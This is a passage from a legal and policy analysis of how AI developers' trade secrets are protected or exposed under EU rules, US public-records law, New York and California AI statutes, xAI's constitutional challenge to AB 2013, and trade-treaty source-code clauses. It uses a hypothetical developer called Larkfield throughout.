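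The judgment could affect Larkfield when an employer's software automatically rejects a job applicant and she asks why. The employer has to answer her, but it may not know how Larkfield's model works. If Larkfield processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, the data protection authority can demand the information it needs directly from Larkfield.

### Extending the judgment to AI models

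The judgment concerned a person's access to her own data. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, want the AI Office to apply the same approach to AI developers, especially to the public summary of training content. At present the developer largely decides how much detail is safe to publish. Under their proposal, it would work like this:

1. The developer shows that a specific disclosure would reveal information that meets the legal definition of a trade secret.
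2. The AI Office or a national authority accepts or rejects the claim in a decision with reasons, which the developer can challenge in court.
3. Even if the claim succeeds, the developer publishes basic facts, such as the categories of data, the languages and the period covered.

Developers would also file confidential annexes with the authorities, for instance on the exact composition of a private dataset. Officials or approved outsiders could examine the annexes in a secure computing environment. A public register would list anonymised decisions, so developers could see which claims had failed.

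Margoni and King doubt that much training data qualifies as a trade secret. Collections like Common Crawl are public, and many others are too loosely defined to count as an identifiable body of knowledge. They think the method for selecting data and private collections, such as annotated medical images, are more likely to qualify. But the EU's template does not require developers to disclose the method, and a rival could not reliably work it out from a list of sources, because many filters could produce a similar list.

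This argument is convincing for the names of sources but less so for their proportions, which would help a rival even without the filter, but the template does not ask for the proportions either.

The legal argument also has a gap. CK had a right to an explanation of a decision about herself, but an illustrator has no right under the AI Act to learn whether Larkfield trained on her drawings. Margoni and King point to public procurement, where the Court of Justice ruled in *Antea Polska* (2022) that an authority must ask a bidder to prove its claim of secrecy and, as far as possible, give the other bidders a neutral account of the information's essential content. The approach therefore already extends beyond data protection, but losing bidders, like CK, have a specific right to protect, in their case the right to challenge the award.

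Margoni and King accept that a staff shortage could become a bottleneck. The AI Office could not rule on every redaction by every developer, but a few published decisions on common questions, such as whether a list of domains can be secret, would settle most of the rest.

### Public-records requests to the US government

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they received from others.

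The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. Lower courts applied a 1974 test that required a business to show that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The newspaper won and the department did not appeal, so a trade association for food retailers took over the case.

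The Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether information could qualify without such a promise. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three who disagreed, would have kept a requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

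Suppose Larkfield gives a federal agency an unflattering test result that may not be a trade secret. Under the 1974 test, the agency might have had to release it. Since *Argus Leader*, the agency could probably withhold the result if Larkfield normally kept such results private and the agency had promised confidentiality. The White House's voluntary framework is supposed to include nondisclosure terms, which could provide that promise.

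Congress narrowed the exemptions in 2016, before the ruling, by allowing agencies to withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. The Supreme Court did not apply this requirement in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated it. Judges have since disagreed about what kind of harm counts when the record comes from a business, so Larkfield cannot be certain that its promise of confidentiality would be enough.

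Before an agency releases a company's information, the company usually gets a chance to object. If the agency rejects the objection, the company can sue to stop the release.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. But the government rarely prosecutes, the statute does not generally cover state officials, and a company cannot sue under it. It also does not cover theft by a hacker who takes over an official's email account.

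### Reports and redactions in New York and California

New York's RAISE Act has its own protection for the reports that developers must file starting in January 2027. Its reporting section, published by the New York State Senate as *Reporting* (2026), exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law. It also requires the new AI office to let only authorized staff see reports on the internal use of frontier models. The section sets no deadline for the office to delete reports.

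The exemption also covers reports on the risks of internal use, but it appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports filed under section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. California's law puts the published documents and these reports in one section, so the error probably arose when New York copied the text. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist who wanted a report could argue otherwise.

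Larkfield would then rely on its second defence, New York's general exemption for trade secrets. According to the Business Council of New York State's *S.5000 (Hoylman-Sigal)/A.1410 (Rosenthal)*, outsiders can already challenge such an exemption and agencies can end it. The council, a business lobby, was opposing a bill because it feared companies would lose their protection if they missed a renewal deadline.

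Developers have more control over documents they publish themselves. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let them black out passages if they explain the redactions where possible. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) allows redactions only when they are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. California allows them on the same grounds.

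For example, Larkfield's safety framework might promise extra safeguards once a model solves a certain number of hacking tasks. Larkfield could black out the number and explain that attackers might learn from it which models were worth stealing. Readers would know that a threshold exists but not whether it is strict. No official has to approve the redaction first, so the company in effect decides whether its own secrecy claim is valid, which the Court of Justice did not allow Dun & Bradstreet to do.

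New York's office could change this. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it demanded the full text, its staff could compare each redaction with the reason given. However, the special exemption for filed reports does not mention frameworks, so the office should first confirm that the general exemption would protect the redacted passages.

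### Companies that claim too much

Under the state laws, a developer risks very little by claiming too much as secret. Few people will notice if Larkfield removes a sentence it should have left in, but it cannot take back a secret it has disclosed, so a sensible lawyer will redact generously. Margoni and King cite a survey by the EU's intellectual property office, which found that courts in several countries had rejected sweeping claims, such as that all of a company's information was secret. But those companies had to defend their claims before a judge, which developers rarely have to do.

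Companies can reasonably reply that harmless facts, such as a model's training compute and its number of parameters, can be revealing in combination. An official who judged each figure separately might release both. Developers should therefore be able to explain such combinations in confidence, and the authority needs staff who can follow the calculations behind them.

Margoni and King also worry that developers could stretch the first term in Article 78's phrase "confidential business information or trade secrets" to cover almost anything, so they want it to mean the same as the second. That narrower meaning makes sense for deciding what the public may see, but less sense for deciding what officials must keep secret. If the AI Office could pass on every embarrassing test result that was not a trade secret, developers would write fewer candid reports. Officials can have a broad duty of secrecy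 while developers still have to publish everything the law requires.

### Regulators that get hacked

Legal duties to keep information secret do not stop hackers, who have broken into the systems of regulators that hold very sensitive information. In February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator that stations inspectors permanently at the largest banks, discovered that intruders had used an administrator's account to read its staff's email. Bloomberg reported that they had access to about 150,000 messages from around 100 officials, going back to 2023. The OCC told Congress in April that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks.

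JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest American banks, responded to the breach by sending the OCC less information electronically, according to Bloomberg. The law still gave the OCC's examiners access to the banks' books, so the breach affected how the regulator got information more than its ability to get it.

Hackers also broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings in 2016 and took earnings announcements before publication. The commission later alleged that traders had used them to make at least $4.1 million. In late 2020, hackers stole documents about BioNTech and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some appeared online a few weeks later, and the agency found that some of the correspondence had been altered.

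These breaches are strong evidence that a regulator cannot guarantee secrecy, but they do not show that developers should give regulators nothing. Drug companies still file their data with the European Medicines Agency because they cannot sell medicines in the EU without doing so. Hackers also attack companies, and a developer's servers hold far more confidential information than any regulator's file.

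The harm from a breach also depends on what the regulator keeps. A stolen copy of Larkfield's documentation form would do far less damage than a stolen copy of its weights. The OCC breach is therefore a good reason for officials to examine weights, working attacks and detailed training methods on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

The EU's procedure makes it harder than it should be to keep sensitive documents off the European Commission's computers. Article 14 of the Commission's implementing regulation requires companies to send documents digitally, with a secure electronic signature. The signature proves who sent a document but does not protect the Commission's copy. A company may use registered mail or deliver documents by hand only if exceptional circumstances make digital transmission impossible or exceedingly difficult. It is unclear whether Larkfield's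 fear of hackers would be enough to qualify, so Larkfield would have to persuade the Commission to inspect the most sensitive documents at Larkfield's offices instead.

A breach would do more damage to the voluntary American arrangement than to the EU's, because a developer that lost confidence in a US agency could, at least formally, decline to take part in the White House's framework. In the EU, it would still have to answer the AI Office's questions or risk a fine.

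### Sharing between authorities

A secret is more likely to leak when more authorities hold a copy. Suppose that each authority has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, an invented figure, and that breaches are independent. If one authority in each of the EU's 27 member states held Larkfield's file, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%.

The EU limits this risk by routing national authorities' requests through the AI Office and often giving those authorities less precise figures. A thief would therefore find less at a national authority than at the AI Office.

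Article 78 applies to every authority that receives the information. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, explains that confidentiality is meant to make cooperation between authorities "trustful and constructive". But the article has only a narrow rule on consulting the authority that supplied the information. The rule applies to certain high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use, when disclosure would endanger public and national security, so it would not normally cover Larkfield's training methods.

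The AI Act also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could use this power to exchange information about a dangerous model with another government, and Larkfield could not veto it. The Act does not define "adequate", so the level of protection would depend largely on the agreement.

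New York's rules on sharing are looser. According to the New York State Senate's text, the state's AI office "may" consider the risk to trade secrets when it passes reports to other government bodies, but doesn't have to. The office's annual report, however, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would suit New York because its AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services. Other states have good reason to want the reports, since a model that escapes its developer's control could damage a hospital or power grid anywhere. Reports on internal use would be particularly valuable because, as Narayan points out, developers often run more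 advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

Even if New York shares reports through a secure platform, another state's public-records law could expose them. New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public-records law, but it cannot change another state's law. If officials in Ohio downloaded Larkfield's report, a journalist could request it under Ohio law, and Ohio's exemptions would determine whether the officials had to release it. Before sending anything, New York would need to check each state's law and get a written promise of confidentiality.

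The office may not have the staff for this yet. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that the office had only just made its first full-time hire. The office could start by letting officials from other states read reports on the platform without downloading them, which would leave fewer copies for hackers to steal and might keep the reports out of those states' public records.

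## Constitutional and trade-treaty limits on forced disclosure

The US Constitution and some trade agreements limit what a government may demand from a developer, in addition to the confidentiality duties that govern what officials may do with the developer's secrets. The main American test of these limits so far is a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, challenging AB 2013, a California law on training data.

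### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for money, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website. The summary has to cover twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types;
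- whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why;
- when it collected the data and first used it;
- whether it used synthetic data.

The law covers models released since the start of 2022, except systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has no exemption for small companies or open models, and fine-tuning someone else's model can be enough to make a company a developer. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

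AB 2013 does not define "high-level", and developers have taken advantage of this. OpenAI's single summary for all its systems lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary names similarly broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes Anthropic's summary as high-level too, but OpenAI's as particularly general. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings learns almost nothing from "public internet data". The EU's template at least requires developers to name the most important websites they scraped.

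### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its summary the next day. It said the summary revealed no trade secrets, but feared that the state would demand more.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and amount of its data and in its methods of cleaning it. As an example of why sources matter, it said that every developer of a legal model can collect judgments from the courts' websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, may get a better model. A rival that learned of the source could use it too. xAI added that consumers care about how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from the details.

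The company made three constitutional claims. It argued that California was taking its property without paying for it, that the state was forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow because it defined neither "dataset" nor the level of detail it required.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, which would have protected it from enforcement while the case continued. To get the injunction, the company had to show that it was likely to win. According to PPC Land, Bernal agreed that xAI could sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found none of its three claims strong enough.

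On property, he found the complaint too abstract. xAI had argued that small differences between companies' datasets are valuable, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unusual or its cleaning methods distinctive. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI may have been cautious because describing a secret in a public complaint reveals it. But courts often let companies file such details under seal, so xAI can still fix this weakness.

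xAI came closer on speech, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, though not a likelihood. He thought it strained credulity to say that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data. However, he had too little evidence to decide whether the law demanded more than it needed to. He also found the vagueness claim premature, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

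Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. He also did not decide whether xAI's actual data sources are trade secrets or how much detail California can demand. The level of detail matters most to developers, because xAI has already published a summary that, by its own account, does it no harm. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts summaries like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will struggle to show that compliance reveals anything valuable. The law would then be safe from xAI's property claim largely because it required so little disclosure.

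xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reported that the court had not ruled by 28 November, that the proceedings before Bernal were on hold, and that the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a win for xAI might leave the main questions open. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

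### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The only Supreme Court case on whether a trade secret can be taken in this sense is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required it to submit health, safety and environmental data. The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

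| Data submitted | What the law said about publication | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing | No. Without an express promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry could not count on secrecy |
| Between the amendments of 1972 and 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could publish all health, safety and environmental data | No. Monsanto knew the terms and chose to register its products |

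The Trade Secrets Act was already in force before 1972, but the Court held that its criminal penalties for officials did not guarantee Monsanto confidentiality. To claim compensation, a company therefore needs an explicit promise of confidentiality in the statute or from the agency.

Tobacco companies won a similar case in 2002. Massachusetts required them to report the ingredients of each brand of cigarette in order of weight, and allowed its health department to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that the law would take the companies' property. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Monsanto had received a registration in return for its data, while Massachusetts was offering the tobacco companies only the chance to go on selling a product that was already legal.

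The Ninth Circuit took a different view of such a bargain in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (August 2025), a ruling that the drug industry's trade association attached to a Supreme Court petition (PhRMA, 2026). Oregon requires drug companies to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases on expensive drugs. The state may publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court held that a manufacturer who dislikes these terms can stop selling in Oregon, just as Monsanto could have sold its pesticides only abroad.

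Oregon had not published any trade secrets under this law, although companies had claimed more than 10,500 by December 2023. PhRMA had asked the court to rule that every possible publication would be a taking, which is much harder to prove than that one particular publication would be. In its petition, PhRMA says the ruling means that drug companies can never bring takings claims. That overstates the ruling, because the judges also wrote that a company's reasonable expectations may vary with the secret.

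The petition, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, concerns whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view on whether to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. The answer could affect AI developers, but their shorter history of regulation helps them. Drug companies have been closely regulated for over a century, whereas in 2022 hardly any law required American AI developers to disclose anything about their training data.

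### Larkfield's claim to compensation

Suppose that Larkfield's list of data sources is a genuine trade secret, and that officials demand the full list instead of a general summary.

| Situation | What Larkfield could reasonably expect | Its claim to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| California makes it publish the list for a model it released in 2023 | Secrecy, because no law required publication when it released the model | Its best claim against a demand for publication |
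| California makes it publish the list for a model it will train in 2027 | Publication, if it offers the model in California | Weak under *Stolfi*, stronger under *Philip Morris* |
| A regulator that has promised confidentiality demands the list | Secrecy from rivals but not from officials | Weak, but strong if the regulator later publishes the list |
| A regulator that has promised nothing demands the list | Little, once it has handed over the list | Weak, perhaps even if the regulator publishes the list |

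The 2023 model gives Larkfield its best argument because the company cannot avoid the duty by withholding a model it has already released. Monsanto, by contrast, could read the rules and decide not to register a pesticide. According to PPC Land, AB 2013 covers even older models that are no longer in regular use, and Sokhansanj agrees that the law's retroactive reach could strengthen a claim like xAI's. California could reply that owners of commercial property have to expect new regulation, a principle the Ninth Circuit repeated in *Stolfi*.

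Disclosure to a regulator takes much less from Larkfield, because its rivals still cannot use the list. If the regulator broke an explicit promise and published the list, Larkfield would be in Monsanto's position between 1972 and 1978. A legal duty of confidentiality therefore restrains officials and gives the company a claim for money if they publish anyway.

A company that wins a takings claim normally gets only money. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a company cannot block a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. xAI argues that a court should block enforcement of California's disclosure law because the state offers no way to claim compensation.

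### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. When a law makes a company say something, courts apply one of three tests:

- The lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information. The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial public interest and must not be unduly burdensome.
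- The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to other commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech. The state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, which it rarely can.

Bernal applied the intermediate test. California wants the Ninth Circuit to treat the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), while xAI wants strict scrutiny. xAI argues that commercial speech must propose a transaction, as an advertisement does, and that a summary of training data does not.

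Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief for California, replies that courts treat health warnings on tobacco as commercial speech even though tobacco companies do not want to print them either. It compares AB 2013's summaries to the ingredient list on a food package. xAI had made the same comparison when arguing that its data was a trade secret.

The comparison works well against the speech claim but not against the property claim, because the tobacco companies won in *Philip Morris*, where the secret was an ingredient list.

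xAI relies heavily on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case brought by the social media company then owned separately by its founder, Elon Musk. A Californian law, AB 587, made social media companies report whether and how they moderated certain types of content, such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit found X Corp. likely to win its challenge to some of these provisions, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported the company, records on its website. The judges accepted that a platform's existing rules might be commercial speech, but they objected to making it reveal its opinions on politically charged questions.

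By this standard, most of AB 2013 looks safe. Whether Larkfield licensed its data and when it collected the data are politically uncontroversial facts. xAI points instead to the duties to explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned it. But the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon requirement that drug companies explain in a written narrative why they had raised their prices, which is a more controversial subject. One of the three judges dissented on this point, and PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

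The method of disclosure also mattered in *Stolfi*, where companies reported to a state agency, which then published the information. The judges considered this less intrusive than making a company address the public itself. They noted that governments require a huge number of such reports, from tax returns to accident reports, and worried about a rule that presumed them unconstitutional. AB 2013 makes developers publish the summary on their own websites, so California could strengthen its case by collecting and publishing the summaries itself.

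The First Amendment can limit a duty to report to regulators even when the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and report confidentially to the state. The judges objected to requiring companies to form and express opinions about that content.

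The state laws on frontier models, which require Larkfield to assess catastrophic risks, may therefore be more exposed to this argument than AB 2013. A test result is a fact, but an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is partly an opinion. Larkfield's opinion on nerve agents is still much less political than a platform's opinion on hate speech, so a court might well uphold the requirement. States could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and descriptions of safeguards instead of risk estimates wherever those are enough.

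In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The ruling suggests that a state may have more trouble defending a reporting requirement the more it depends on prediction.

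Sokhansanj warns that xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech would also threaten disclosure laws outside AI, such as those on finance and the environment. Even the Knight First Amendment Institute, a leading free-speech group, opposes xAI here. It told the court that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about products. The stakes are high for AI because, as Simpson (2026) observes in *xAI v. Bonta*, transparency requirements are now central to regulation while political support for stronger rules seems to be fading.

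### Licensing a release as a restraint on speech

A licensing law would make a developer wait for permission to release its model, which a reporting law does not. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, so a developer that wanted to release its weights could argue that weights are speech and that the licence is censorship.

The argument that source code is protected speech comes from disputes about encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which could include posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew the ruling to reconsider the case with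 more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech.

A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. A reader can learn nothing from the few weights that Jeremy Howard quoted. A developer could answer that researchers study weights with software and discuss what they find, much as musicians share scores that most people cannot read. This is a reasonable argument for protecting some releases, but it is weaker than Bernstein's because musicians can read scores without software.

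Even if weights count as speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's function. A licence requirement that depended on a model's ability to break into computers would have a similar defence, unlike one that depended on the model's political answers.

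The claim is also weaker for a model behind an API. The developer does not publish the weights, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Other courts may disagree, particularly about users' right to receive information.

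The way officials run a licensing scheme also affects whether it is constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. Later cases also require standards that limit officials' discretion. The federal review that delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 had no published standards, deadline or right of appeal. If a court treated the release as speech and participation in the review as compulsory, the review would be hard to defend, though the administration could reply that OpenAI had agreed to wait. A law with clear criteria and a short deadline would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

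### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements have clauses protecting source code, which limit what governments can demand from foreign developers. Negotiators wrote them to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business there.

Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, is one of the broadest trade-treaty limits on forced disclosure. None of the three countries may demand access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a company from another member. The source-code clause in the Trans-Pacific agreement that eleven countries signed in 2018 covers only mass-market software and does not mention algorithms.

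The North American clause has an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to make its code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. The agreement also has a national security exception and general exceptions, such as one for measures necessary to protect human life.

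Suppose Larkfield were a Canadian company that sold its model in New York:

| Demand | Would Article 19.16 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A summary of training data, or test results | No. Neither is source code or an algorithm |
| Source code, after a serious incident | No, if officials keep it confidential |
| Source code from every developer before release | Probably, unless another exception applies |
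| The model's weights | Unclear. Weights are learned numbers, but Larkfield could argue that together with the code they express an algorithm |
| Access to source code for a private auditor | Unclear. The exception names regulators and courts |

If Larkfield were American, it could not use the clause against New York, because the clause protects only companies from the other two countries. Even the Canadian company could not sue under it and would have to persuade Canada's government to bring a dispute against the United States.

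The clause does not affect the European Commission's inspections, since the EU is not a party to the agreement. The EU and the United States have no trade agreement with a similar clause, so an American developer could not use one to keep inspectors away from its code. A British developer might try to use the EU's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom, which also protects source code but makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online. An inspection for harmful manipulation of users would fit the online safety exception well. For an inspection about chemical weapons, the EU would probably rely on the agreement's general exceptions for public security.

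The United States used to be the leading supporter of trade-treaty clauses that limit governments' power to demand source code. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such a clause, and for proposals on the free flow of data, in World Trade Organization talks on digital trade. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, wanted to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Business groups objected that other countries would find it easier to demand American companies' code. Both sides had a point, because a clause that keeps a foreign government from copying a company's software can also stop it from routinely checking that software. The text that most participants in the talks settled on in July 2024 has no clause on source code.

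The Trump administration has returned to the older position in some of its deals. A trade agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to provide access to source code as a condition of doing business there. The North American agreement called for its three members to review it in July 2026, which gave them a chance to revisit Article 19.16.

The word "specific" in that article needs the most attention for AI. Under this wording, an official can examine a foreign developer's code after a break-in, but the wording fits poorly with evaluators who work inside the company all year without a particular suspicion to investigate. Negotiators could solve this by extending the exception to routine safety supervision and to independent experts whom a regulator appoints, while keeping the duty to protect the code.
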